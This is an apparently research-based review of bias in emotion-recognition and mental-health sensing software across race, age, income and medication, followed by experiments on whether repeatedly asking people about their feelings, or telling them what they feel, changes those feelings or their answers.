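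Skin conductance shows a similar pattern in one study of people who had experienced trauma. *Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone* reports that Black participants had a lower resting level than white participants, by 0.69 standard deviations, but found no detectable difference in how strongly the two groups' skin responded to a threat signal. A model that used the raw level could therefore underestimate arousal in Black users. Using changes from each person's own level might avoid this error.

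Other studies of skin responses disagree, so they give developers no basis for a standard correction by race. *Adverse Childhood Experiences Underlie Race‐Related Differences in Neural Reactivity to Stress* found no main effect of race on stress ratings, heart rate or skin responses during a stress task. Martínez, Franco-Chaves and colleagues (2014), in *Ethnic Differences in Physiological Responses to Fear Conditioned Stimuli*, found stronger responses in Puerto Rican men than in men from Massachusetts, but no difference among women. *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity* found that the skin's response to a mood can vary even within one person, depending on whether they are using a native or a second language.

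### Labels from outside the group

A model trained on observers' labels learns the observers' misreadings too. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) examined this with 875 tweets from Los Angeles in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. About half were rich in features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The reference labels for those tweets came only from three African American annotators who speak AAVE. Labels for the other tweets could come from any of the twelve annotators.

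SpanEmo, a popular text model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and in 60% of those in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors overall, but it made them 2.8 times as often on AAVE as on general American English, and it missed joy four times as often on AAVE.

The AAVE speakers labelled tweets as angry more often than the outside annotators did, so a reluctance among these speakers to see anger can't explain why the models seemed to detect too much of it. The models' labels for joy, anger and disgust generally matched the outside annotators' labels better than the AAVE speakers', and profanity had a stronger effect on both the models' and the outside annotators' labels. An audit that relied on the outside annotators' labels would therefore have missed some of the models' error.

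Three people can't represent a whole dialect, the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and nobody asked the writers what they felt. SpanEmo's error rates may be high because the researchers counted an emotion as present at a score of just 0.05. GPT-4o-mini shows a similar disparity without that cut-off, which makes the main finding more convincing.

Newer language models still associate race with emotion. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), GPT, Llama, Claude and Nemotron models responded to headlines as people of different races, sexes and ages. The models tended to attribute more negative feelings to Black characters than to white ones. This is evidence of a stereotype, but it doesn't show how often the models misread what a real Black user writes.

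### Facial software by race, age and sex

The best-known audit of facial emotion software dates from 2018, when Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both rated Black players' faces as more negative than white players'. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) recounts that Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled just as much. Gender Shades, another audit often cited in the same debate, mainly tested software that classifies gender, as *Ethics and bias in emotional AI* points out.

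Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, tested two research models on FairFace, a large set of photographs with seven race labels assigned by observers. Of the faces that the models classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23.4% of the white faces were actually smiling, compared with 33% of Black, 35.6% of East Asian and 37.7% of Southeast Asian faces. The differences for Latino and Middle Eastern faces were not statistically significant. The gap was wider for neutral faces, which made up 32.7% of the white faces given these negative labels and 51.2% of the Black ones.

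These percentages don't directly show how often the models misread a smile. If FairFace has fewer photographs of Black people who look angry or sad, smiling faces will make up a larger share of the Black faces labelled "negative", even if the models misread everyone's smiles equally often. Khan and Stinson's result is a reason for suspicion, but the share of each group's smiling faces that the models misread would be stronger evidence.

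*The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (Li, Yeh and Huang, 2023) measured accuracy more directly. It tested FaceReader, a commercial program popular with researchers, and DeepFace, a free one, using only posed photographs whose emotion at least 90% of human raters agreed on.

| Correctly classified | FaceReader, Western faces | FaceReader, East Asian faces | DeepFace, Western faces | DeepFace, East Asian faces |
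|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100% | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Surprised | 100% | 93% | 68% | 65% |
| Angry | 98% | 65% | 86% | 62% |
| Sad | 100% | 59% | 79% | 48% |
| All four | 99.6% | 89% | 87% | 77% |

The bottom row understates the problem for therapy because more than half of the East Asian pictures showed happy faces, which both programs handled well. FaceReader misclassified about four in ten sad East Asian faces and no sad Western ones. The figures for sad and angry East Asian faces are rough, since they come from only 46 and 34 pictures, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

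Among the East Asian faces, FaceReader was right for 92% of younger people and 77% of older ones, while DeepFace was right for 80% and 61%. Neither program's accuracy differed detectably between men and women.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which model treats groups most equally. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared seven models and four common training datasets. Race was the largest source of imbalance in the datasets. Two newer types of model, ViT and CLIP, had the most bias even though they were often at least as accurate as the others.

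*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested three general-purpose AI models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 672 photographs of 43 actors. It found no significant difference in accuracy by the actor's race or sex. This is encouraging, but a sample of 43 actors includes few people of each race, and posed expressions are the easiest kind to recognise.

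The draft paper *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?* (Tae, Park and Choi, 2026) suggests that the accuracy gap between races depends on the model. On 1,440 computer-generated Black, white and Korean faces, accuracy differed between races by 3.9 percentage points for large commercial models and by 9.4 to 17.1 points for smaller ones that can run on a user's own computer. A developer who chose a small model to keep patients' video private would therefore have more reason to audit it.

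General-purpose models also tend to miss negative emotions, which affects everyone in distress. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* found that the vision-language models it tested were strongly biased towards "happy" and often failed to detect any fear, disgust or anger. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* found that such models also recognised positive emotions better than negative ones in voices and gestures. Voice software still needs audits like Dorn and colleagues', covering different accents and using labels from people who share the speaker's accent.

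Findings about one program don't carry over to another. *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing* (Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier audits with different results. In one, African Americans and people over 40 scored higher on measures of smiling. Another found worse performance for people over 34, but better recognition of some facial movements on Black faces.

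### Phone data and depression risk

Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, audited a model that used phone data instead of facial data. The data covered 650 Americans' locations, screen unlocks and estimated sleep over 16 weeks. The model estimated whether a person would score at least 10 on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire on which 10 is a common threshold for clinically significant symptoms. It used no demographic information.

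The model's AUROC was 0.55, barely better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. It was 0.50 for Black participants, 0.46 for people with family incomes under $20,000 and 0.45 for people without health insurance. The published uncertainty ranges come from reshuffling the same participants 100 times, so they are too narrow for small groups, such as the 43 uninsured people.

The model also ranked people poorly across employment groups. It gave unemployed people without significant symptoms a lower risk than depressed people from other employment groups only 38% of the time. It ranked depressed people with jobs above healthier people from other employment groups 43% of the time. The model seems to have treated signs of being out of work as signs of depression.

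Adler and colleagues traced some of these errors to behaviour that was linked to depression in opposite ways in different groups. One feature measured how regularly people moved around on a 24-hour cycle. A rise of one standard deviation in regularity was associated with about 19% lower odds of depression in families earning $60,000 to $99,999, but about 35% higher odds in families earning under $20,000. The model learned to associate regular movement with a lower risk of depression, which is wrong for the poorer group.

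The researchers suggest that poorer people's trips may be more stressful, such as visits to offices to claim benefits. They collected the data from 2019 to 2021, so regular travel may also have meant risking infection by going to work during the pandemic. Staying at home is just as ambiguous, since one person may be avoiding friends while another works remotely. Similarly, more phone use in the morning was associated with less depression among people aged 18 to 25 but more depression among those aged 65 to 74, though the older group had only 22 people.

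The study included only Android users and left out the 31% of participants who had skipped a questionnaire period, which may have changed the makeup of the sample. But other work supports its explanation of why phone-based models perform poorly in large populations. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites a study in which depression prediction from location data did much worse in a large, varied sample than among students. *PULSE* (2026) cites a test of 18 algorithms on four datasets, in which many results fell close to chance when a model moved from one dataset to another. Neither comparison shows which groups get the worst errors.

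### Medicines, muted expression and difficulty naming feelings

Patients in mental health care often differ from the people in these tests in ways that change the signals. Beta-blockers, which some people take for the physical symptoms of anxiety, slow the heart. Stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) can speed it up. Some antidepressants increase sweating, while drugs that block the neurotransmitter acetylcholine reduce it. A watch that compares patients' readings with their own earlier ones would eventually adjust to a steady dose, but it could classify the drop in heart rate when a patient starts a beta-blocker as recovery.

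Some people with depression or schizophrenia show little emotion in their faces or voices even when they feel it strongly, so software may classify them as neutral. Li and colleagues note that researchers already use facial software to assess people with autism, personality disorders and social anxiety. Yet their audit, like many others, used posed photographs, which can't show how accurately the software classifies the emotions of people whose faces barely move.

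Autistic people may express feelings in ways that annotators misunderstand, and a model trained on those annotators' labels would learn the same errors. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) warns that systems which recognise only some forms of expression convey to users that other forms aren't normal.

People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their own feelings, which makes their self-reports a less reliable reference for auditors. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people and people with depression.

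Few studies test these patients directly, partly because researchers exclude them. Adler and colleagues left out people who reported bipolar or psychotic disorders, and the Dutch study of Garmin watches in students left out people in treatment. An audit for clinical use would have to record medication and diagnosis and report missed distress separately by medication and by diagnosis, which none of the audits above does.

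### More varied data, personal baselines and separate thresholds

The most common proposal is to train models on data from a wider range of people. Rosalind Picard, who heads the Affective Computing Research Group at MIT, asks for "a lot more diversity in the data" in an article from IEEE EMBS, a biomedical engineering society. Khan and Stinson sampled two popular sets of training faces and found that only 4% of the pictures showed people with the darkest skin tones.

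Training on more varied data has helped only a little where researchers have tested it. Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a version of GPT trained further on more diverse writing, such as community oral histories. Latimer wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often in AAVE as in general American English, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. It was also slightly less accurate overall than GPT-4o-mini.

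Gaps between groups have also remained when separate models were used. According to *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding*, FaceReader's maker reports that its East Asian model does about 10% better on Asian faces than its general model. But Li and colleagues had already used the East Asian model for the results in the table above.

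Personal baselines can correct for differences in resting HRV or skin conductance, but not for behaviour that means different things for different people. If regular movement goes with depression in one person and with health in another, the software needs self-reports from both to learn the difference. Baselines can also hide long-lasting distress, because someone who has been anxious for months will look normal compared with her own recent average.

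Fitting models to individuals can improve accuracy without making the sensor data useful. When Adler and colleagues personalised their model, its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.68, but predicting that each participant's first questionnaire score would never change gave more than 0.80. *PULSE* cites better results for mood models personalised within a country. Such results should also be compared with a prediction of no change.

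Developers could also set a different alert threshold for each group. In the invented example, the app would need a lower threshold to catch 32 of group B's 40 distressed moments, and lowering it might raise false alarms from 12 to 50. The app would then miss the same share of distressed moments in both groups, but group B would get about twice as many false alarms as group A, and accuracy for group B would fall to 71%. The app would also have to know which group each user belongs to, though people belong to several at once.

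Whether a separate threshold can close the gap between groups without extra errors depends on what causes the gap. If everyone in one group scores lower by the same amount, it can. If the score separates distressed people from calm ones less accurately in that group, no threshold can make up the difference. With an AUROC of 0.46, as in Adler and colleagues' lowest-income group, lowering the threshold flags additional healthy people at about the same rate as depressed ones.

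## Experiments on whether reporting a feeling changes it

Developers train and test emotion software on self-reports, which assumes that asking people how they feel doesn't change the feeling much. Psychologists have questioned this assumption since at least 1983, in early accounts of surveying people repeatedly during daily life. The concern matters more now that phone apps can prompt people several times a day for months.

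### Three things a question can change

When a phone asks a teacher about her stress in the middle of a lesson, the question may change the feeling itself, her awareness of it, or only the way she answers. If the feeling changes, she is calmer or more tense a minute after answering. If her awareness changes, she is as tense as before but now knows it, and after a week she notices that it happens with one particular class. If only her answers change, it is because by the second week she knows the questions by heart and has settled on what a four means, so she may give a four to a feeling she would have called a five on the first day.

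Different effects of reporting a feeling can produce identical ratings. If a user's ratings fall from five to four over two weeks, researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether she feels better, understands herself better or uses the scale differently. They need a comparison to tell these effects apart, and each kind of comparison leaves some uncertainty.

| Comparison | What a difference would show | What it leaves open |
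|---|---|---|
| Prompts against no prompts | Taking part changed something | Whether questions about feelings were responsible |
| Questions about feelings against questions about hunger or thirst | Questions about feelings had an effect of their own | Whether feelings or answers changed |
| Nine prompts a day against three | More questions have a larger effect | Any effect that three prompts already produce in full |
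| A question seen for the first time against one seen before | Familiarity with the question matters | The effect of joining a study at all |
| Reports against an outside measure of the same thing | People changed how they answer | Felt emotion, which has no such outside measure |

Many studies make none of these comparisons and only look for a trend in the ratings. This can reveal a slow drift, but not a change that begins with the first prompt and persists, or distress that rises after each question and fades before the next.

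### Naming a feeling in the laboratory

Affect labelling is thought to calm people. In *Affect labeling*, Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory (2022) tested when it does. In their first experiment, 63 adults saw 60 very unpleasant photographs twice each. On one viewing they chose which of two emotion words better described their feeling, and on the other they looked at the picture and chose a coloured frame. They then rated their distress from 1 to 9.

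People reported less distress after choosing a word. The timing made no detectable difference, whether they chose while looking at the picture, straight afterwards or 10 seconds later. Each timing had only about 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and results from a 10-second delay are weak evidence about what happens when a therapist asks that evening.

The second experiment added milder pictures, and 79 people labelled their feelings while looking. Labelling again lowered distress for the intense pictures but raised it for the mild ones. Both effects were small, at about 0.3 standard deviations of the differences between people. Badly chosen words are unlikely to explain the increase, because participants rated the words as very accurate.

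Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory suggest that an emotion word brings related negative feelings to mind. A horrifying picture has already done that, so the word adds little. But a strong word paired with a mildly unpleasant picture may call up more distress than the picture did. They also propose that labelling stops an emotion from fading but makes people more aware of distress, which helps them recover when the distress is strong.

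Labelling may have changed how people rated their distress without changing the distress itself. It moved both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale, but someone who has just picked a strong word for a mild picture may give a higher number just to match it. The experiment measured distress only by ratings, so it can't rule this out.

*Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies* (Nook, Satpute and Ochsner, 2021) examines how naming an emotion affects people's attempts to feel better. In the first study, 80 people looked at 24 unpleasant pictures and rated their feelings, then saw the same pictures again with new instructions. A quarter just looked, and a quarter said aloud the main emotion they felt. Another quarter used cognitive reappraisal, which here meant inventing a less upsetting story about the picture, and the rest named their emotion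 and then reappraised. The table gives the average change in unpleasant feeling on a seven-point scale.

| | No reappraisal | Reappraisal |
|---|---|---|
| Did not name the emotion | −0.06 | −1.66 |
| Named the emotion | +0.03 | −0.63 |

Naming an emotion barely changed it, but people who named their emotion before reappraising got less than half the benefit of reappraisal. The comparison was unfair because everyone had about 12 seconds per picture, so people who named an emotion first had less time to reappraise the picture by inventing a story about it.

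A second study, with 60 people in the analysis, corrected this by giving everyone six seconds to name or look and then six seconds to regulate or look. About half the participants used reappraisal. The others practised mindful acceptance, in which they acknowledged the feeling and let it go. Naming still made both methods less effective, but by about a quarter of a point, compared with about one point in the first study. Based on a calculation from the published averages, naming removed roughly a third of the benefit of reappraisal and somewhat under half of the smaller benefit of acceptance. Much of the large effect in the first study may therefore have come from the lost time, though the studies also differed in other ways.

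Brain recordings show that the effect of labelling an emotion can depend on when researchers measure it. Liang and Lin (2023), in *Current and lasting effects of affect labeling on late positive potential*, analysed data from 32 students. The students labelled pictures as negative or neutral, matched them to other pictures with similar emotional content, or just viewed them. The late positive potential is an electrical response that begins about 0.4 seconds after a picture appears. It is usually larger for emotional pictures, which researchers take as a sign of attention.

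The later part of the students' response to negative pictures was larger when they labelled the pictures than when they matched or viewed them. When the same pictures reappeared moments later, the response was smaller for those they had labelled. At the end of the whole task, labelled pictures produced a smaller response than those only viewed, but no smaller than matched ones. Any lasting effect may therefore come from judging a picture's emotional content, with or without words. The students labelled the pictures rather than their own feelings, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone answers "How do you feel?".

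### How naming can dampen a feeling and fix it in place

Nook and colleagues propose that naming a feeling can "crystallize" it. They draw on Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. On that view, the teacher's tight chest before a lesson could become worry, anger at a colleague or just the effect of too much coffee. Once she settles on "worried", she can think of evidence for that interpretation more easily than evidence against it. To reappraise the feeling, she then has to undo the interpretation she has just made. Nook and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that finding the word takes effort and leaves people less motivated to regulate their emotions.

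Dampening and fixing are compatible, since naming a feeling may weaken it and also make its interpretation harder to change. The teacher could become a little less tense when she picks "worried" and then find it harder to decide that she is only tired. Over months the overall effect might change again, because knowing what she usually feels could help her plan. Nook and colleagues raise that possibility, but a laboratory session can't test it.

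Details of the task probably matter too. Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory offered people two words, while Nook and colleagues had people find their own, which takes more thought. Nook and colleagues also note that earlier experiments often asked people to label something in the picture instead of their own emotion, and that labeling the picture may calm people more.

Both sets of results are relevant to apps that ask users to name a feeling and then offer help. An app that offers only strong emotion words to someone who feels slightly bad may make that person feel a little worse. An app that asks for a word and then immediately starts a reframing exercise uses the order that Nook and colleagues found unhelpful. However, neither experiment involved anything from the participants' own lives, so the results are a better reason to test an app's sequence than to change it.

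### One or two weeks of questions in daily life

In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 90 students to three groups of 30. A phone prompted each student ten times a day for a week. One group rated ten positive states, such as "cheerful" and "proud", and another rated ten negative ones, such as "anxious" and "hopeless". The control group rated the most unemotional states the researchers could find, including thirst, itching and the urge to urinate.

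The researchers expected positive feelings to rise and negative ones to fall, but neither changed detectably. Symptoms of depression did fall by the end of the week, but returned to their earlier level within a month. Since this happened in all three groups, including the students who rated their thirst, questions about emotions probably didn't cause the drop. Without the control group, the researchers could easily have concluded that a week of tracking emotions briefly relieves depression.

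Three limitations weaken the null result for emotions. Negative ratings averaged only about 13 out of 100, which left little room for improvement. The groups also rated different states, so the researchers could compare trends but not levels. And all the students received prompts, so the experiment can't show whether prompting itself affected how they felt.

In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned students to answer questionnaires of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day for 14 days, and analysed data from 151 of them. Positive feelings fell slightly, from 4.74 to 4.63 on a seven-point scale. Negative feelings and rumination (dwelling on troubles) showed no detectable trend. Neither more prompts nor longer questionnaires made the average feelings change more.

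The results on emotional awareness were contradictory. Of the 50 students interviewed, 64% said the study had made them more aware of their emotions. One had always thought of themselves as a pessimist and was surprised to have rated their happiness above five out of seven almost every time. Another realised that public transport lowered their mood. But ratings of "At the moment, I am aware of my emotions" fell from 3.76 to 3.49, and exploratory analyses showed no rise even among the students who had reported greater awareness.

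Eisele and colleagues suggest that the first prompts may have raised the students' emotional awareness, which then returned to its usual level as the questions became routine. In that case the interviews and the ratings could both be right. Alternatively, the students may have remembered a few striking moments and described them as a steady change. A third possibility is that learning something about oneself, as when the student found out they were not a pessimist, differs from being aware of one's emotions at a given moment.

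The clearest changes were in how the students answered. They took 4.4 seconds per item at the start and 3.4 at the end, and each person's ratings varied less from one prompt to the next. The variance in ratings of positive feelings fell by 26%. Real moods seldom become that much steadier in two weeks, so the students had probably changed how they used the scale. They may have learned to use it more consistently, which would improve the data, or grown tired of it, which would make the data worse. The link between pleasant events and positive feelings weakened, as would be expected if the students were tired of the scale, but the link between events and negative feelings did not.

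In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) varied how often they asked 313 students about their feelings. About half received three prompts a day for a week, and the rest received nine. Average mood didn't change in either group. Emotional clarity, meaning how certain people are about what they feel, rose by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale over the week, and the rise did not differ detectably between the groups.

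Ottenstein and colleagues measured clarity by asking students how easy it had been to rate their mood and how certain they were of the rating. Anyone who fills in the same form 20 times will find it easier, whether or not their feelings have become clearer, so the rise in reported clarity may not mean that a few questions a day help people understand their feelings. Both groups answered the clarity questions three times a day, and the extra prompts asked about mood, personality and the current situation. The experiment therefore shows that additional mood ratings did not add detectably to the rise in clarity. It can't show that three prompts a day caused the rise, because no group went without them.

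### When the answers drift

People may also answer differently the first time they are asked. *Routinely randomize potential sources of measurement reactivity* (Arslan, Reitz and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential study in which Shrout and colleagues randomly assigned people to different starting dates. Participants reported more negative states at the start than later. Because the starting dates were random, the pattern could not come from people joining when they felt unusually bad. Shrout and colleagues called it initial elevation bias, and their typical estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.34 standard deviations.

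If this bias makes a new user's first ratings too negative, later ones will look like progress even if the mood app has done nothing. A personal baseline taken from the first days would carry the error into every later comparison.

Arslan and colleagues tested whether the elevation occurs because a question is new to people or because they have just started the study. They used 60,982 diary entries from 1,345 women who took part for up to 70 days. Each evening, the women were shown a random selection of six questions on topics such as loneliness, irritability, stress and mood. On the fourth day, some women saw the loneliness question for the first time while others had already answered it, but both groups had been in the study equally long. If the newness of a question causes the elevation, the women seeing it for the first time should have reported more loneliness.

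Across the six questions, seeing a question for the first time changed answers by between −0.06 and +0.06 points on a five-point scale, where answers typically varied by about one point. New questions therefore cause little bias of their own in a diary like this one. The design could not test whether people give higher answers to every question when they first start a study, which is the situation a new app user would be in. The women also rated themselves from "less than usual" to "more than usual", and such a scale may hide slow changes, since what counts as usual can shift along with the feeling.

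The best way to detect a change in how people answer is to measure the same thing without asking them. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, did this for physical activity and sitting. For a week, 315 American adults wore a motion sensor on the thigh and answered five prompts a day. Some were randomly assigned to report on the past 120 minutes and others on the past five minutes.

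In the 120-minute group, people reported about 15 more active minutes per hour than the sensor recorded on the first day, 12 more on the fourth day and 14 more on the seventh. The sensor readings stayed fairly stable, so participants had changed how they reported their activity more than how much they moved. Without the sensor, a researcher might have taken the drop in reported activity during the first half of the week to mean that people were moving less. The gap was larger in the five-minute group, at about 20 minutes per hour, but Toledo and colleagues found no systematic change in it.

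This is mildly reassuring for emotion research, because most mood prompts ask about "right now", and short recall periods seem to produce steadier reporting. Answers about the whole day or week may drift more. But researchers have no objective measure of sadness comparable to a thigh sensor. Smartwatch stress scores can't serve as one, because they barely track how people say they feel.

### People with suicidal thoughts and people in mourning

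Most of these experiments used healthy students, who risk less from a question about their mood than the patients for whom developers build monitoring apps. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied 82 adults with current suicidal thoughts. For three weeks, the participants answered four questionnaires a day on topics including their mood and their wish to live or die. Each had made a safety plan with a researcher beforehand.

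On average, neither mood nor suicidal thoughts showed a trend. Scores on a separate questionnaire about suicidal thoughts improved slightly from before to after. But of the 58 participants who gave feedback, 22% said the questions had worsened their mood, 18% said the questions had triggered suicidal thoughts and 10% said the questions had made such thoughts worse. Another 22% said their mood had improved.

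The feedback and the flat trends can both be accurate, because a question that upsets someone for half an hour won't affect a rating made four hours later. Even among the 13 people who said their mood had worsened, negative feelings did not rise over the three weeks, which fits brief reactions better than a lasting decline. The trend analysis was also imprecise. Taken at face value, the published standard error for the daily change in suicidal thoughts (0.14 points, on a scale of about ten) is too large to rule out a drift of several points over the study.

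Kivelä and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell what would have happened without the questions. They cite a controlled study in which one group answered questions about suicidal thoughts for 14 days and another answered questions about other negative experiences. The groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-harm. This is stronger evidence that the questions cause no lasting harm on average, but it doesn't rule out the short-lived distress that some people describe.

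In *Exploring reactivity effects of self-monitoring prolonged grief reactions in daily life*, Franzen and Lenferink (2025) recruited 184 adults bereaved three to six months earlier. They randomly assigned 90 to report grief reactions when prompted, five times a day for two weeks, and 94 to a waiting list without prompts. Afterwards, the groups did not differ detectably in symptoms of prolonged grief, post-traumatic stress or depression.

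Most people in the monitoring group did not change by a clinically relevant amount. Those who began with more severe grief were more likely to improve, and Franzen and Lenferink suggest that self-monitoring may help them. But people with high scores often score closer to the average the next time whatever they do, so it is useful to compare them with people on the waiting list whose grief was equally severe.

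The design of the MoodMonitor trial could separate several of these effects in depression. Its protocol, *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)* (van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2016), describes a plan to recruit 160 people with mild to moderate symptoms for 12 weeks. One group would rate their mood on a phone, another would rate how energetic they felt, and the third would only complete a depression questionnaire at the start, after six weeks and after 12 weeks. Most weeks would have one prompt a day, which is closer to ordinary app use than ten a day.

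If both phone groups improved more than the questionnaire group, daily self-monitoring would be the likely cause. If only the mood group did, the likely cause would be the question about mood. But users could immediately see a graph of their ratings, so any effect might come from the graph instead of the question. The trial was also small, with about 40 people per group at the end, and the researchers wanted to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. By a rough calculation from the correlations they assumed, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of around 0.15, so the trial would often miss a difference of 0.25.

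### What a model learns from answers to questions

When passive sensing models are trained on self-reports, every training example comes from a moment when someone was asked about their feelings, even though developers often promote passive sensing as a way to estimate feelings without asking. If the question changes the feeling or the answer, the model learns to predict the changed version and applies it to times when nobody asked.

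The following numbers are invented. Suppose labelling raises mild distress and lowers strong distress, as Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory found. The developer pairs each rating with the user's heart rate measured just before the prompt.

| | Quiet moment | Bad moment |
|---|---|---|
| Distress if nobody asks (0–10) | 2 | 8 |
| Distress rating after the prompt | 3 | 7 |
| Heart rate above the user's usual level | 0 beats per minute | 12 beats per minute |

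A model trained on the ratings learns that distress = 3 + (heart rate above usual ÷ 3). In a bad moment with no prompt, it estimates 3 + (12 ÷ 3) = 7, although the user's distress is 8. If the app offers help only from 7.5 upwards, the user isn't offered any. The developer cannot detect the error, because the test ratings also come from prompts and the model predicts them perfectly. Collecting more ratings in the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong formula.

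When the label is accurate depends on which effect produced the shift. If the prompt lowers the user's distress to 7, the label is right for the minute after the question but wrong for other times. If the prompt changes only the answer, the label is wrong for both. In either case, the labels are right for a developer who wants to predict what a user would say when asked, which is all some apps need.

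Changes in how people use a rating scale can distort alerts even when their average rating stays the same. An app might flag positive mood when it falls two standard deviations below the user's starting average. If ratings follow a bell curve, it would flag about 2.3% of them at first. If the variance then fell by 26%, as Eisele and colleagues found over two weeks, and the average did not change, the app would flag only about 1.0%. The user would seem to have fewer than half as many very low moments, perhaps only because she had stopped using the ends of the scale.

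The errors that arise when reporting a feeling changes it are probably smaller than others in emotion recognition. In daily-life studies, the average shift is a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale, too little to explain why watch readings and self-reports disagree so widely. This effect matters more when a model or therapist tracks small changes in one person over time, because the drift can be as large as those changes.

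### Average effects and individual reactions

Asking people about their feelings for one to three weeks seems to change those feelings little on average. But an average near zero can mean that hardly anyone reacts, or that some people feel better and others feel worse. There is better evidence that the questions change how people answer. The evidence on whether they change people's awareness of their feelings depends on how researchers ask about awareness.

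Ottenstein and colleagues estimated that mood rose over the week in 53% of students and fell in 47%. Clarity rose on average but fell in 35%. Eisele and colleagues also found that students changed in quite different ways. Moods go up and down during any week, with exams, quarrels and good news, so these figures don't show that the questions helped some people and hurt others.

If prompts help some people and harm others, changes should vary more in a group that gets prompts than in one that doesn't, even when both groups have the same average change. Researchers can check for this in trials with an unprompted group, such as Franzen and Lenferink's. They could also switch prompts on and off for the same person over several periods. Ottenstein and colleagues swapped the two groups' prompt frequencies in a second week, but their published analysis covers only the first week.

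Eisele and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Conner and Reid in which frequent questions about happiness were associated with falling happiness in people high in neuroticism or depression, and with rising happiness in others. Eisele and colleagues did not find this pattern, but their questionnaire covered many topics and their sample may have been too small to detect it.

The link between symptom severity and people's response to the questions also differed between groups. Among the people with suicidal thoughts, those with more severe depression and anxiety were more likely to say the questions made such thoughts worse, whereas among the bereaved, those with the most severe grief were more likely to improve. A clinician who sets up daily mood questions for a very unwell patient therefore can't rely on the average result, and would do better to ask after a few days how the patient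 finds the questions.

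## Experiments on telling people what they feel

A teacher whose watch displays "high stress" may accept that as how she feels, whereas an app that asks how she feels leaves the answer to her.

People have to interpret what they notice in their bodies, and a device can influence that interpretation. If the teacher feels restless and sees "high stress" on her watch, she may remember an argument from that morning, decide it is still bothering her, and begin to feel worse. If she feels fine, she may assume the watch has detected something she can't feel, and her answer when asked how she feels may change more than the feeling itself.

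### One skin signal, three descriptions

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) examined people's expectations of emotion trackers and their reactions to them. The 188 people surveyed showed strong interest in automatic stress and emotion tracking, and many expected it to measure their emotions objectively.

An experiment with 64 participants compared three ways of presenting feedback based on skin conductance (EDA). One described the signal as showing that the person was "stressed", another that they were "alert and engaged", and the third gave no description. The descriptions had a statistically significant effect on what participants thought they felt. Participants described ways of testing the system's output but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

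That belief is partly right, since a skin sensor can detect changes in sweating that the wearer doesn't notice. But EDA didn't show whether participants' state was pleasant or unpleasant, and they seem to have taken that from the words.

Explaining how a system works doesn't reliably correct such beliefs. When users of a working emotion-detection system could see more of how it operated, some thought it was more accurate and others thought it was less accurate (Springer and Whittaker, 2018, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*).

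### False heartbeats

Psychologists have studied false bodily feedback since the 1960s. In the best-known experiment, Stuart Valins showed 60 male students pictures of semi-nude women while playing recorded sounds. Students who believed the sounds were their own heartbeat gave the highest ratings to pictures that came with a quickening beat. The same sounds had almost no effect on students who took them for noise. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, describes the experiment.

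The effect can outlast the false belief. *Persistent effects of information about internal reactions* (Valins, 2005) reports an experiment in which students learned afterwards that the heartbeats had been fake. They accepted this, but their attitudes to the pictures were the same as those of students who still believed the heartbeats were real. Valins attributes this to self-persuasion, in which people who think their heart has reacted to a picture look for something attractive in it, and still see what they found after learning that the heartbeat was fake.

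Participants may also guess what the experimenter expects and answer accordingly. *False physiological feedback and emotion* (Beck, Elliott and colleagues, 1988) reports four experiments that tested this. The effect appeared even when the feedback lasted only five seconds, which earlier researchers had considered too short for people to search a picture for a cause. It also appeared in many variations that did not seem to meet its presumed conditions. These results make self-persuasion less convincing as a full explanation and leave open the possibility that participants were guessing.

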